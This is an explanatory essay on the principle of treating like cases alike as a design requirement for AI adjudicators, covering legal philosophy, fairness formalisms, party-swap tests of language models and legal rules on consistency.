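# Treating like cases alike as a design requirement for AI adjudicators

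## The principle and its terms

"Treat like cases alike" is among the oldest maxims of justice. Under it, anyone who decides cases, such as a judge, an examiner or a complaints officer, should consider what happened and what the rules require, not who the people involved are. Philosophers have argued over its meaning since antiquity, and social scientists have tested whether real judges follow it. It has recently become a problem for engineers too, because AI systems mark essays, screen social media posts and draft decisions in commercial disputes.

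Suppose a contractor repairs a roof and sends an invoice for £8,000, but the customer doesn't pay and says the chimney still leaks. An adjudicator reviews the contract, photographs and emails and decides that the customer owes £8,000. The adjudicator then receives the same file with only the contractor's name changed, from Daniel Marsh to Dariusz Marszałek, and decides that the customer owes £6,500.

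An *adjudicator* is a person or system that applies a standard to a particular case and issues a decision that affects someone. A *party* is anyone whose conduct, work or claim the adjudicator judges. This includes a student who hands in an essay and the author of a post, as well as the two sides of a lawsuit. An *irrelevant-party effect* is a change in the decision caused by a fact about a party, when that fact should not count under the governing standard. The contractor's name has no bearing on what the customer owes, so if the new name caused the drop of £1,500, the drop is an irrelevant-party effect.

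Two decisions are not enough to establish that, however, because the adjudicator might also have varied between £8,000 and £6,500 if it had decided the original file twice. Unwanted variation between decisions on the same case is *noise*, and repeating both versions helps distinguish it from an effect of the name. Suppose the adjudicator decides each version a hundred times, with no memory of the earlier rounds. The awards average £7,600 for Marsh and £6,900 for Marszałek, and noise gives each set a standard deviation of £500. Noise alone would typically separate two such averages by about £70, so the £700 gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. A *party-swap test* is an experiment like this one, which changes a fact about the party and keeps the rest of the case the same.

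*Bias* is error that leans in one direction on average, across cases or for a group of parties. An adjudicator that cut a tenth off every sound invoice would be biased against contractors even if it ignored their names. Conversely, a Polish name might raise some awards and lower others, making many of them wrong, but with effects that cancelled out for Polish contractors as a group. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction when testing 16 AI models on Chinese criminal cases. They count how often a sentence changes when they swap one fact, which they call inconsistency, and reserve "bias" for changes that lean systematically one way. Their inconsistency count probably includes some noise, since a model can also change its answer when no fact has been swapped.

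### Aristotle and Hart

Writers usually credit the maxim to Aristotle, though its familiar wording does not appear in the discussion of justice in book V of his *Nicomachean Ethics*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Plato's *Laws* and Aristotle's *Politics*. Book V explains what equality between people means when somebody has to decide between them, and it gives a different account for each of two kinds of justice.

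One kind of justice that Aristotle describes governs the sharing of honours, money and other common goods. It involves at least four terms, two people and two shares, and requires the shares to be proportional to the people's merits. If A and B are the merits and C and D are the shares, then A/B = C/D. Partners who put £30,000 and £10,000 into a business should therefore split a profit of £8,000 as £6,000 and £2,000. Aristotle observes that quarrels start when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. Everyone agrees that shares should follow merit, he says, but democrats define merit as the status of a free citizen, oligarchs as wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats as excellence. An examination grade seems to be a share of this kind, and people disagree about whether it should reward only the finished answer or effort as well.

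The other kind corrects wrongs in dealings between individuals. Aristotle lists sales, purchases and loans among these dealings, so the roof dispute belongs here. Merit is irrelevant, whether a good man has defrauded a bad one or the reverse, because "the law looks only to the distinctive character of the injury". The judge takes the gain from one side and restores it to the other. The customer has not paid for £8,000 worth of work, so the judge should order her to pay the contractor £8,000, regardless of either party's character.

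That is a prohibition on irrelevant-party effects from some 2,300 years ago. But Aristotle thought a party's status sometimes counts. He says a little later that a man who wounds an official should be punished as well as wounded in return.

Status can be irrelevant in one case and relevant in another under the same principle. The best-known modern explanation comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in the chapter "Justice and Morality" of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart says the idea of justice combines a constant precept, "Treat like cases alike", to which he adds "and treat different cases differently", with a varying criterion for when two cases are alike for a given purpose. Words such as "tall" also depend on a varying criterion, which is why a tall child may be no taller than a short man. Any two people are alike in some respects and different in others, so the precept remains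 an "empty form" until somebody supplies the criterion. According to *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, a host of thinkers have made this complaint. Under a law against homicide, for example, it would be unjust to punish red-haired murderers differently from other murderers, and equally unjust to refuse to distinguish the sane from the insane.

Hart thinks an adjudicator, as opposed to a legislator, can often find the criterion easily, because the law itself fixes which resemblances matter. If a statute bars unlicensed builders from recovering payment, the adjudicator must consider whether a contractor was licensed, but still must not consider his surname. A defendant's occupation is normally irrelevant to a sentence, but it can matter legally where the charge is taking bribes, so Hu and colleagues removed such cases from their test of occupation.

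Hart accepts an uncomfortable consequence of this division of labour, which is that officials can justly administer an unjust law. They could do so even with a law that excludes people from public parks because of their colour, provided they punish only those who really broke it, and only after a fair trial. Similarly, an AI system that enforces a platform's foolish rule identically against everyone is even-handed, but that doesn't make the rule a good one.

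Hart also says that to apply a law justly to different cases is to apply the same general rule "without prejudice, interest, or caprice". These three words correspond closely to separate faults in an adjudicator. Prejudice produces irrelevant-party effects, interest is a stake in the outcome, and caprice is what a statistician would call noise.

### Three demands

People who invoke the maxim may be asking for any of three requirements. An adjudicator can meet one while failing another, so it helps to name each.

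*Repeatability* means deciding the same case the same way each time. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) studies decisions on whether to release defendants on a personal bond. It starts from the expectation that a judge who meets the same case again will decide it the same way, then asks whether the outcome depends on which judge a defendant gets. *Party neutrality* means that irrelevant facts about the parties do not affect the decision. *Sensitivity to the merits*, Hart's added clause, means deciding cases differently when they differ in ways that matter.

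These requirements place different conditions on the adjudicator's chance of upholding a claim. Suppose the adjudicator in the roof dispute can only uphold or reject the claim, and let p be the probability that it upholds the claim in a given file. Two independent decisions on that file will then disagree with probability 2p(1−p), so repeatability requires p to be close to 0 or 1 on every file. Party neutrality requires p to stay the same when a party's name is changed from Marsh to Marszałek. Sensitivity requires p to be high when the contractor did the work and low when he did not.

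The three adjudicators in this example differ in neutrality, consistency and responsiveness to the merits. The first decides by tossing a coin, which is neutral between the parties, but two decisions on the same file will disagree half the time. The second is a prejudiced clerk who reads the papers carefully but rejects every claim from a contractor with a foreign-sounding name. He never contradicts himself, so he would get a perfect score on a test of repeatability alone. The third is a conscientious but erratic arbitrator who has an 80% chance of upholding any good claim and a 20% chance of upholding any bad one, whatever the contractor's name. She is neutral and responds to the merits, but two of her decisions on the same file will disagree 32% of the time.

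A rule that awards every contractor the full invoice has no noise and no irrelevant-party effect, but it also pays contractors who never turned up. A developer who trains an AI adjudicator only to give stable answers and ignore names could therefore get a perfect score with a system that ignores the entire file. A test of stability or indifference to names means little without a test of whether the decisions follow the merits.

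None of these demands quite requires an adjudicator to repeat whatever it decided last time. *Equality and the Rule of Law* presents the principle as binding people in certain institutional roles, and only once they have treated someone justly in a certain way. On that reading, an adjudicator who wrongly turned down Marsh owes Marszałek a correct decision, not the same mistake. That seems right, although it makes the duty harder to audit, because two identical decisions may both be wrong.

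### Reasons for the principle

Judges have called the maxim both fundamental and banal. Walker (2010), a British judge, recalls in his speech *Treating like cases alike and unlike cases differently* that his colleague Lord Hoffmann called it "a general axiom of rational behaviour" but immediately doubted whether stating it could settle anything. The reasons for the maxim matter more than the maxim itself, and they do not all support the same requirement.

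Predictability is mainly an argument for repeatability. People can plan their lives and their business only if they know in advance how officials will apply the rules, an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) follows through Locke, Bentham and Hayek. A contractor who cannot tell whether a valid invoice will be accepted has to charge more to cover the risk or demand payment up front. But predictability is a poor argument against the prejudiced clerk, because everyone can foresee that clerk's decisions.

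Equal respect fills that gap. Hoffmann, in a passage Walker quotes, links the European Convention's ban on discrimination to the Enlightenment belief that every human being deserves equal respect, and concludes that characteristics such as race, caste or noble birth can seldom justify a difference in treatment. Hale (2018), in *Equality and Human Rights*, gives the legal version, that everyone is subject to the same laws, "no matter who they are". On this argument, Marszałek was wronged both by losing £1,500 and by having his claim count for less because it was his.

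The remaining reason is distrust of power, which is a reason to object to both noise and prejudice. An adjudicator who must treat like cases alike has less room to reward friends or act on a mood. Locke contrasted settled, published laws with "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees", rulings that a ruler makes up as he goes along. In *Ghaidan v Godin-Mendoza* (2004), a House of Lords case about whether a same-sex partner could take over a tenancy, Baroness Hale wrote that "Power must not be exercised arbitrarily", and that looking for a rational basis whenever the state distinguishes between groups is an important discipline.

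### How a language model comes to decide a case

A *language model* is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each word or word-fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers set the model's internal numbers by training it on enormous amounts of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. The model learns whatever regularities help it to predict, including ones that an adjudicator should ignore. For example, Hu and colleagues note that higher courts tend to hear graver cases, so a model trained on judgments might learn to predict a harsher sentence merely because a higher court is sitting.

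The *prompt* is the text the model receives. For the roof dispute, it might contain an instruction to act as an arbitrator, the relevant law, the contract and both sides' statements. If the prompt includes the contractor's name, the name enters the calculation of every word the model generates. An instruction to disregard the name may well help, but it is only more text in the same prompt and does not remove the name from the calculation.

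*Temperature* is a setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of each word. Usually, the program raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the model is about to write the verdict, and "upheld" has probability 0.6 and "rejected" 0.4. The chance that the program picks "upheld" is 0.6 at temperature 1, about 0.69 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.55 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the program takes the most likely word.

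It is tempting to think that temperature 0 makes a model treat like cases alike. At most it delivers repeatability, and not reliably even that, since Hu and colleagues note that identical prompts can still produce different answers at that setting. Its effect on party neutrality is stranger. If "upheld" has probability 0.52 for Marsh and 0.48 for Marszałek, temperature 0 turns a difference of four points into certain victory for one and certain defeat for the other. If the figures are 0.95 and 0.60, both men win every time and a far larger difference disappears from view. (Real models usually write out reasons before the verdict, which complicates the arithmetic, because one different word early on can send the whole argument elsewhere.)

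The model produces only text, which something else has to turn into a decision. In grading, the prompt contains the question, the marking scheme and the student's answer. The model writes comments and a mark, and ordinary software copies the mark into the record. In content moderation, the prompt contains a platform's rule and a user's post. The model returns a label such as "violates", and software hides the post or passes it to a human moderator.

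The American Arbitration Association, a large US provider of private dispute resolution, offers an AI system that drafts awards in construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses. Both parties must agree to use it. The association trained the system on its own past construction awards, according to its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025). *The AI Arbitrator*, an article from the law firm Troutman, describes a method of structured prompts and conversational AI. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties file their claims and evidence, the system summarises them, and the parties check the summaries. The system then analyses the key issues, a human arbitrator comments on the analysis, and the system drafts an award. The arbitrator revises the draft where necessary and issues it.

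The parties see the final award but not the draft. The human arbitrator is formally the adjudicator, and an irrelevant-party effect in the draft harms Marszałek only if it remains after the arbitrator revises it. An automatic grade or removal has no such revision stage unless someone adds one.

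## Which facts about a party may count

A contractor's surname has no bearing on what a customer owes him for a roof. It is less clear whether the award should change if he is insolvent or has lost three similar disputes in the past year, and the maxim "treat like cases alike" does not help an adjudicator decide. Hart thought the maxim incomplete for that reason. Peter Westen, an American law professor, thought it so empty that lawyers should give it up.

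### Westen's objection

In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), Westen agreed with Hart that the maxim needs a rule to pick out the likenesses that matter. Without one, it would cover either nobody, since no two people are alike in every respect, or everybody, since any two are alike in some. But he argued that anyone who has the rule no longer needs the maxim. Suppose the rule is that a customer must pay the agreed price for work done as agreed. One adjudicator applies it correctly to Marsh's file and another to Marszałek's, and each awards £8,000. The awards match because both adjudicators followed the rule, and comparing them adds nothing.

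Westen also thought talk of equality did harm because it distracts people from the rights in dispute. He concluded that equality "should be banished from moral and legal discourse as an explanatory norm".

Some complaints about unequal treatment are really about being denied something one is entitled to. Waldron (1991), in *The Substance of Equality*, imagines a country where the police leave white citizens' demonstrations alone but always break up black citizens' demonstrations. Breaking up everyone's demonstrations would not satisfy the black demonstrators, because they want their right to assemble. Similarly, an adjudicator could equalise the two roof awards by cutting Marsh's to £6,500, but both contractors would then be £1,500 short.

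In *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, Burton (1982) replied that rules are as empty as equality. The US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech". If a state made it a crime to hang the governor in effigy, a court would have to decide whether the act is more like criticising the governor in public or more like hanging a person. The word "speech" does not settle that, so the court has to reason from likeness. Burton argued that if emptiness is a reason to banish equality, it is also a reason to banish rules, which would leave lawyers with nothing to argue with. That seems right about how people apply rules, and it is a useful warning to anyone who expects the wording of a policy to settle every case. But the maxim still does not supply the answer, because the court needs some view of what free speech is for before it can tell which comparison is closer.

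Waldron accepts much of Westen's argument but asks how people choose their principles. A proposal to count graduates' votes twice applies the same test to every voter, so anyone who objects has to say why it is the wrong test. Waldron thinks such arguments often rest on the equal worth of human beings, which is an idea of equality with real content. Westen (1983), in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, had answered earlier critics who found independent moral content in equality by arguing that the emptiness lies in the meaning of the word.

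Johnson and Jordan (2025) formalize the maxim in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*. They derive Aristotle's rule of proportional shares from it, so it cannot be vacuous, but they also find that it settles far more cases than most people would want, and in ways that most philosophers would reject.

Westen's main point still holds for a designer, because the maxim cannot supply the list of facts that an AI adjudicator must ignore. The designer has to take that list from the statute, the marking scheme or the platform's policy, and argue for it where those don't cover the question. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* describes likeness as something people ascribe to cases rather than discover in them. An examiner on a pass/fail course gives the best pass and the barest pass the same grade, knowing that the work is very different, because the scheme makes the difference irrelevant.

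The designer also has to write the list of relevant facts before testing the system. Waldron mentions a party guest, the only redhead present, who announces that redheads should always get a double helping of cake. A developer who sees the test results first can similarly adjust the list to suit them, for example by deciding that company status was relevant all along after finding that the system favours limited companies over sole traders.

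### Consistency when the right answer is unclear

Westen's argument is strongest where a rule produces one correct answer and the adjudicator knows it, but many cases are not like that. Strauss (2002) posed the maxim as a question in the working paper *Must Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, and Marmor (2004) asked nearly the same question in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* about cases where the reasons don't determine an answer.

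Marmor's simplest example is an armed robbery for which any sentence from 8 to 12 years would be proportionate. One court has imposed 10 years, and Marmor asks whether a second court wrongs a robber by imposing 12 for an identical crime. The second robber cannot say that 12 years is too much, but he might reasonably suspect prejudice. Marmor grants that uniform sentences would help to dispel the suspicion, but he doesn't think this counts for much, since published reasons and appeals may do it better, and a prejudiced judge can nearly always find some difference between two cases. Predictability also has a drawback, because courts that must repeat earlier decisions cannot experiment. Marmor ends without a general answer.

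His doubts are about repeatability and largely don't apply to party neutrality. Even if any sentence from 8 to 12 years is acceptable, it doesn't follow that the robber's surname may decide which one he gets. Similarly, the designer of an AI system with a range of defensible awards might tolerate some noise within that range and still forbid any link between the awards and the parties' names.

Perry (2023), in *Precedent and Fairness*, makes a stronger case for repeating an earlier decision. He agrees that one wrong decision is no reason for another. If the earlier decision was correct, however, he thinks that departing from it is unfair as well as mistaken, and an adjudicator often cannot be certain which decision was correct. Let P₁ be the probability that the earlier decision was right and P₂ the probability that the new adjudicator's view is right. Let C be the value of deciding correctly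 and F the extra value of fairness. Following the earlier decision has the higher expected value when

P₂ × C < P₁ × (C + F).

If the two adjudicators are equally reliable, then P₁ = P₂ and any positive F breaks the tie. Perry compares this to choosing between two closed boxes, one of which holds $100. If someone has promised a $50 bonus if the money is in the right-hand box, it makes sense to choose that box.

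This gives consistency some value of its own, but less for software that improves quickly. Suppose an old AI adjudicator got 60% of yes-or-no claims right, its replacement gets 90% right, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the replacement is right six times out of seven. The replacement should then follow the old decision only if fairness is worth more than five times as much as correctness.

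### One fact, two charges

A customs officer might take £2,000 to let a lorry through unchecked, and also steal a £2,000 motorcycle from a neighbour. His occupation is central to the bribery charge because the wrong is selling an official power. If a tester changed "customs officer" to "baker" in the bribery file, it would no longer describe the same offence. Making that change in the theft file should not affect the sentence he receives.

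Even the rule "occupation is irrelevant to theft" is too broad. If the officer took the motorcycle from a customs pound, using keys he had for his job, many courts would consider the theft worse because of the breach of trust. For each entry on the list, the designer therefore has to specify the decision as well as the fact, and when the exception applies.

In refugee law, adjudicators must consider most of the facts about a party that they would usually ignore. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons that include race, religion and nationality. Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025), in *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*, point out that these protected characteristics are thus part of the legal grounds for granting a claim. An adjudicator who could not see an applicant's religion might be unable to decide a claim of religious persecution.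 But if the same applicant later disputes a roofer's invoice, the adjudicator in that case should ignore the applicant's religion.

### Measuring how alike two cases are

Computer scientists have tried to write the maxim as a formula. The best-known attempt comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), and goes by the name of *individual fairness*:

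D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here x and y are two people or, in adjudication, two cases. The number d(x, y), between 0 and 1, measures how different they are in ways that matter to the decision. M is the adjudicator, and M(x) gives the probability of each possible decision in case x. D measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. When the adjudicator can only uphold or reject a claim, D is the difference between the chances of upholding it in the two cases. The formula requires the probabilities of the decisions to differ by no more than the cases do.

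If two roof files differ only in the contractor's name, d should be 0 and the chances of success must be equal. If one file also contains a photograph of a small leak, and somebody sets d at 0.1, chances of 0.95 and 0.85 would satisfy the formula, but 0.95 and 0.60 would not. The formula only limits how much the chances can differ, so an adjudicator who tosses a coin in every case satisfies it. It captures "treat like cases alike" but leaves out Hart's addition that different cases should be treated differently.

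Dwork and colleagues assume that a suitable measure of distance, d, exists. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), policymakers have to define it, which is difficult. They must decide, for example, whether a leaking chimney is closer to a missing tile or to a late invoice. If they let a foreign surname add 0.1 to the distance, the formula will permit a ten-point penalty for having one. Westen's objection therefore applies to the formula too. The condition is also hard to test, since *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) finds that no method based on sampling can guarantee it for every pair of cases.

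### Imagining a different party

The main alternative compares a party with the person he would have been. Kusner and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives a version of their definition that amounts to this:

P(Ŷₐ(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

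A is the protected attribute, such as ethnicity or sex. The party's actual value of A is a, and a′ is any other value. X stands for everything else in the file, and x for what this party's file contains. U stands for background factors that neither A nor X causes. Ŷ is the decision, y is a possible outcome, and the subscript gives the value of A in the world under consideration. P means probability, and the vertical bar precedes what the adjudicator actually observes about the party. The equation must hold for every y and every a′.

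To use it, an analyst needs a *causal model*, a set of assumptions about what influences what. The analyst works backwards from Marszałek's file to his likely background factors, such as how careful a roofer he is. The analyst then changes where he grew up from Kraków to Leeds, works out what else would have changed, and asks for the decision again. His emails would probably be in more fluent English. If the adjudicator treats fluent emails as a sign of honesty, his chances improve and the adjudicator fails the test, though changing only his name might not have revealed the problem.

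That is an advantage, but suppose that builders who trained abroad find it harder to get a licence, and that a statute bars unlicensed builders from recovering payment. Marszałek has no licence and loses, but in the imagined world he has one and wins. An adjudicator who faithfully applies the statute therefore fails as well. The designer must decide whether the adjudicator should correct for the link from upbringing to licence or whether lawmakers have chosen to accept it, and the equation does not settle that. Kusner and colleagues themselves conclude that fairness requires an explicit model of the causal structure of the world. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that somebody must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world.

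### Whether race or sex can change alone

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, an American legal scholar and sociologist, thinks the problem is more basic than the choice of model. Her 2019 article *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* takes its title from a television sketch in which the comedian disguises himself as a white man and finds that shops and banks now treat him generously. The sketch presents race as a surface that someone can change while the person underneath stays the same.

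Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is a social category made up partly of a history, patterns of where people live and work, and the meanings that others attach to their appearance and conduct. A researcher who tries to change only a person's race must either hold these things fixed, and with them much of what race consists of, or let them vary and so change more than a single fact. On her view, nobody can find discrimination simply by isolating the effect of race "alone", because deciding what to compare requires an account of what the category is and why certain treatment of its members is wrong. The same argument applies to sex.

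The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin had offered one answer before she wrote. In 2011 they proposed that researchers study the effect of a decision-maker's *perception* of race, which an experimenter can alter without altering anybody's race. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger has since observed, in a 2022 article on signal manipulation, that many discrimination experiments change a signal of race, such as a name on an application, rather than race itself.

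With this answer, the party-swap test still works but supports a more modest conclusion. "Marszałek" suggests a nationality, but it may also suggest a religion, a first language or a recent arrival in the country. If the award falls, the test has shown that the name lowered it, but it takes further argument to show that *Polishness* did. An adjudicator's duty often doesn't depend on that argument, because the name should not affect the sum owed, whichever of these things it suggests. The objection is a bigger problem for counterfactual fairness, which requires working out what Marszałek's whole file would have contained if he had been someone else.

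### Proxies

An adjudicator that is not told a fact about a party can still respond to it through a *proxy*, a permitted or unnoticed feature that reveals a fact that should not count. Postcodes can reveal ethnicity where people live in separate neighbourhoods, and height gives some indication of sex. An examiner might infer a student's background from dialect. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls merely leaving out the protected attribute "fairness through unawareness", and judges it too permissive because of proxies.

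Language models are good at picking up indirect cues to traits such as gender. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for benefits such as a promotion or a mortgage. He gave the models each pair of documents twice, with the genders swapped, so neither sex had the better material overall. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time, and 54.1% of the time when he deleted the gender field but kept the names. Nearly two-thirds of the tilt away from 50% therefore remained, probably because the models inferred gender from the first names. In a similar experiment on ethnicity, a very small difference disappeared once he removed the explicit field, so a proxy does not always have a measurable effect.

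Deleting every proxy is not a solution either. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) notes that even reasonable predictors such as study time can depend on protected attributes. An adjudicator who ignored everything correlated with ethnicity or sex would have little left to consider. Some proxies also matter in their own right. One of Waldron's examples is a police force whose minimum height excludes more women than men. The force applies the rule to everyone alike, so the argument has to be about whether officers need to be that tall. The designer of an AI adjudicator also has to ask what a feature contributes to the decision apart from what it reveals about the party's protected attributes.

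### Equal treatment and equal results

*Group fairness* compares groups rather than individual parties. Its simplest version, *demographic parity*, requires the adjudicator to find in favour of members of each group at the same rate. This can conflict with treating like individuals alike.

Suppose two groups of contractors, A and B, bring 100 claims each, and 80 of A's claims and 50 of B's are sound. An adjudicator who makes no mistakes upholds 80 claims from A and 50 from B. To equalise these numbers without changing the total, the adjudicator would have to uphold 65 claims from each group, rejecting 15 sound claims from A and accepting 15 unsound ones from B.

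| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound claims | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Upheld on the merits | 80 | 50 |
| Upheld with equal results | 65 | 65 |
| Chance that a sound claim succeeds, with equal results | 81% | 100% |
| Chance that an unsound claim succeeds, with equal results | 0% | 30% |

A contractor with a sound claim would now do better by belonging to group B, an irrelevant-party effect that the adjudicator has introduced deliberately. Dwork and colleagues show that individual fairness produces roughly equal results when the groups' cases are similarly distributed, but otherwise permits a gap as large as the distance between the two distributions. Here, if sound and unsound claims are a distance of 1 apart, the permitted gap is 30 percentage points. For institutions that want to give preferential treatment, Dwork and colleagues also offer ways to force equal results while preserving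 as much individual fairness as possible.

Counterfactual fairness may not escape the conflict, although its inventors meant it to protect individuals. If decisions depend only on background factors, and those factors are distributed identically in both groups, both groups will succeed at the same rate, which is demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* treats the two standards as practically the same. That equivalence depends on the causal assumptions, and Ricardo Silva, one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, rejected it in a 2024 note.

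Measures of equal treatment between groups can also conflict with each other. Suppose groups A and B each bring 100 claims, of which 80 of A's and 50 of B's are sound. An imperfect adjudicator upholds 90% of sound claims and 10% of unsound ones in both groups. It therefore upholds 74 claims from A, of which 72 are sound, and 50 from B, of which 45 are sound. Its error rates are equal, but an upheld claim is 97% likely to be sound if it comes from A and only 90% likely if it comes from B. Rozado describes this conflict as a mathematical consequence of the groups' different starting rates of sound claims.

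An adjudicator deciding who owes what under an existing contract should judge each claim on its merits. It generally has no authority to aim for more equal results, though a legislature or a university may have good reasons to do so. A gap in results between groups is still worth investigating, because the adjudicator may be misjudging which claims are sound. Barale and colleagues say that a disparity is unfair only when legitimate, legally relevant factors cannot explain it, and that standard suits an AI adjudicator too.

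### Writing the list for an AI adjudicator

An AI adjudicator can use the legal method of letting the governing rule determine which facts are relevant, but its designer has to write down much that a human arbitrator would leave unstated. In the roof dispute, the contractor's surname should not count. His insolvency should not affect what the customer owes, though it might affect whether he must put up security for the customer's legal costs. His three earlier defeats are irrelevant unless they bear on a fact in dispute, such as whether he knew that a certain tile leaks. The adjudicator should not treat fluent English as evidence of his honesty, but it must still interpret a badly worded email to work out what the parties agreed.

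With entries that specific, a tester can change the surname and require the same award, then change the wording of the agreement and require a different one. Neither individual fairness nor counterfactual fairness can supply the entries, but individual fairness is a useful way to state the requirement once they exist. Counterfactual fairness is harder to use for single disputes, because few files contain enough information to support a causal model of a party's life. Deleting names and protected attributes doesn't guarantee that they have no effect on the award, since a language model may infer them from what remains.

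## Legal rules on consistency

A list of relevant facts is of little use to Marszałek unless he can complain when an adjudicator ignores it. Legal systems have several procedures for complaining that a decision is inconsistent with others. They differ in who may complain, what the complainant must compare, what the decision-maker must then show, and what remedy is available.

### Precedent and distinguishing

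In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a higher court's ruling on a point of law binds the courts below it. When the important facts of a new case match those of an earlier binding decision, called a *precedent*, the judge must either follow the reasoning behind the earlier result or *distinguish* the precedent by identifying a difference that matters in law. If the judge does neither, the losing party can appeal on that ground, and the appeal court can reverse the judge's decision.

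In *Hoenig v Isaacs* (1952), a decorator charged £750 to decorate and furnish a flat, but some of the furniture had defects that would cost about £55 to fix. The English Court of Appeal held that the customer owed the price minus the cost of the repairs. In *Bolton v Mahadeva* (1972), a contractor installed central heating for £560, but it heated the house badly, gave off fumes and would cost about £174 to repair. The same court distinguished the decorator's case and awarded the contractor nothing for the heating. The repairs came to 7% of the price in the first case and 31% in the second, so the court could say that the decorator had substantially done the job and the heating contractor had not. If Marsh caused the leak at the chimney and it would cost £600 to fix, he can rely on the decorator's case and claim £7,400, but if it would cost £2,500, he may get nothing.

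A precedent would bind nobody if judges could distinguish it on any ground they liked. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Authority of Law* (1979) that a later court may only narrow an earlier rule by adding a condition, and that the narrower rule must still justify the earlier result. The heating case meets these requirements, because the decorator still wins under a rule that the defects must be minor. But a court could also meet them by adding the condition that the contractor be called Marsh, provided that Marsh won the earlier case. Raz's requirements keep a rule consistent with past results, but they don't specify which facts are relevant.

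John Horty, another philosopher, has expressed a similar constraint in a form that a program can check. Let R be the reasons the earlier court relied on in finding for the winner, and L all the reasons on the loser's side. W′ and L′ are the reasons on the corresponding sides of the new case. The new court must decide the same way if

R ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L.

A later case must be decided the same way as an earlier one if everything the earlier court relied on is present again and the other side has nothing new. Suppose a contractor won because he had finished the roof, although the customer complained about a small leak and a week's delay. Another contractor who has finished a roof, and whose customer complains only about a small leak, must win too. This is easy to check once somebody has decided which facts amount to the same reason.

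### Conflicts between courts

Courts in civil-law countries work mainly from written codes, and a single earlier decision usually doesn't bind them. A long series of decisions that agree on a point carries much more weight, under a doctrine called *jurisprudence constante*. A judge may still depart from such a series, and any appeal is then normally about whether the judge misread the code.

One argument for trusting a series of consistent rulings over a single ruling is statistical. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make their errors independently. When five judges agree, they are right 1,024 times out of 1,025. Agreement among five thousand rulings from one language model would not give the same assurance, because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes.

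Courts of equal rank can also reach opposite conclusions. Nejdet and Perihan Şahin's son died in 2001 when a Turkish military plane crashed, and they claimed a pension for families of people killed in the fight against terrorism. Turkey's military administrative court rejected the claim because it saw no sufficient link between the flight and that fight. The ordinary administrative courts had awarded the pension to other families of victims of the same crash.

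The Şahins complained to the European Court of Human Rights that they had not had a fair trial. In *Şahin v. Turkey* (2011), the court asked whether there were "profound and long-standing differences" between the national courts, whether national law provided a way to resolve them, and whether it had been used and with what effect. By ten votes to seven, the court found no violation. It accepted that consistency takes time to achieve and that independent courts may reach different conclusions, as long as each gives proper reasons. If the Şahins had won, they would have received only a declaration of a violation and perhaps compensation, because the court cannot overturn a national judgment.

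The law sets a low standard of consistency for two courts that disagree about the same plane crash. Its justification is judicial independence, which hardly applies to a company running two copies of an AI adjudicator.

### Agencies that change their position

US government agencies may abandon their earlier policies, but they have to explain why. A person harmed by the change can ask a court to set the decision aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious". The complainant compares the agency's new position with its old one, so they don't need to find another person who was treated better.

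The Supreme Court said in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009) that an agency changing its position must ordinarily show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons for the new policy, but doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better. The agency may have to say more if people have relied on the old policy or if the change contradicts its earlier findings of fact. The case concerned a 2004 decision by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, that even a single swear word could be indecent. Earlier rulings by the Commission's staff had allowed such words. The Commission openly disavowed those rulings but didn't penalize the broadcaster, because existing precedent would have permitted the broadcast. It then applied the new policy to two older Fox broadcasts, again without a penalty. The Court upheld the Commission's reasoning.

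The dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 2012, and this time Fox won because the agency had not given it fair notice of the new policy before the broadcasts. An agency can therefore explain a change adequately and still act unfairly by applying it to earlier conduct.

In *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court reviewed a policy change that the Department of Labor had barely explained. The department had said in 1978 that service advisors at car dealerships were legally exempt from overtime pay, as the law firm Faegre Drinker recounts in *Supreme Court Decides Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016). Dealers organised their pay around that view until the department reversed it in 2011. The Court called "unexplained inconsistency" a reason to find a change arbitrary, but it only required the lower court to interpret the statute again without giving the 2011 rule controlling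 weight.

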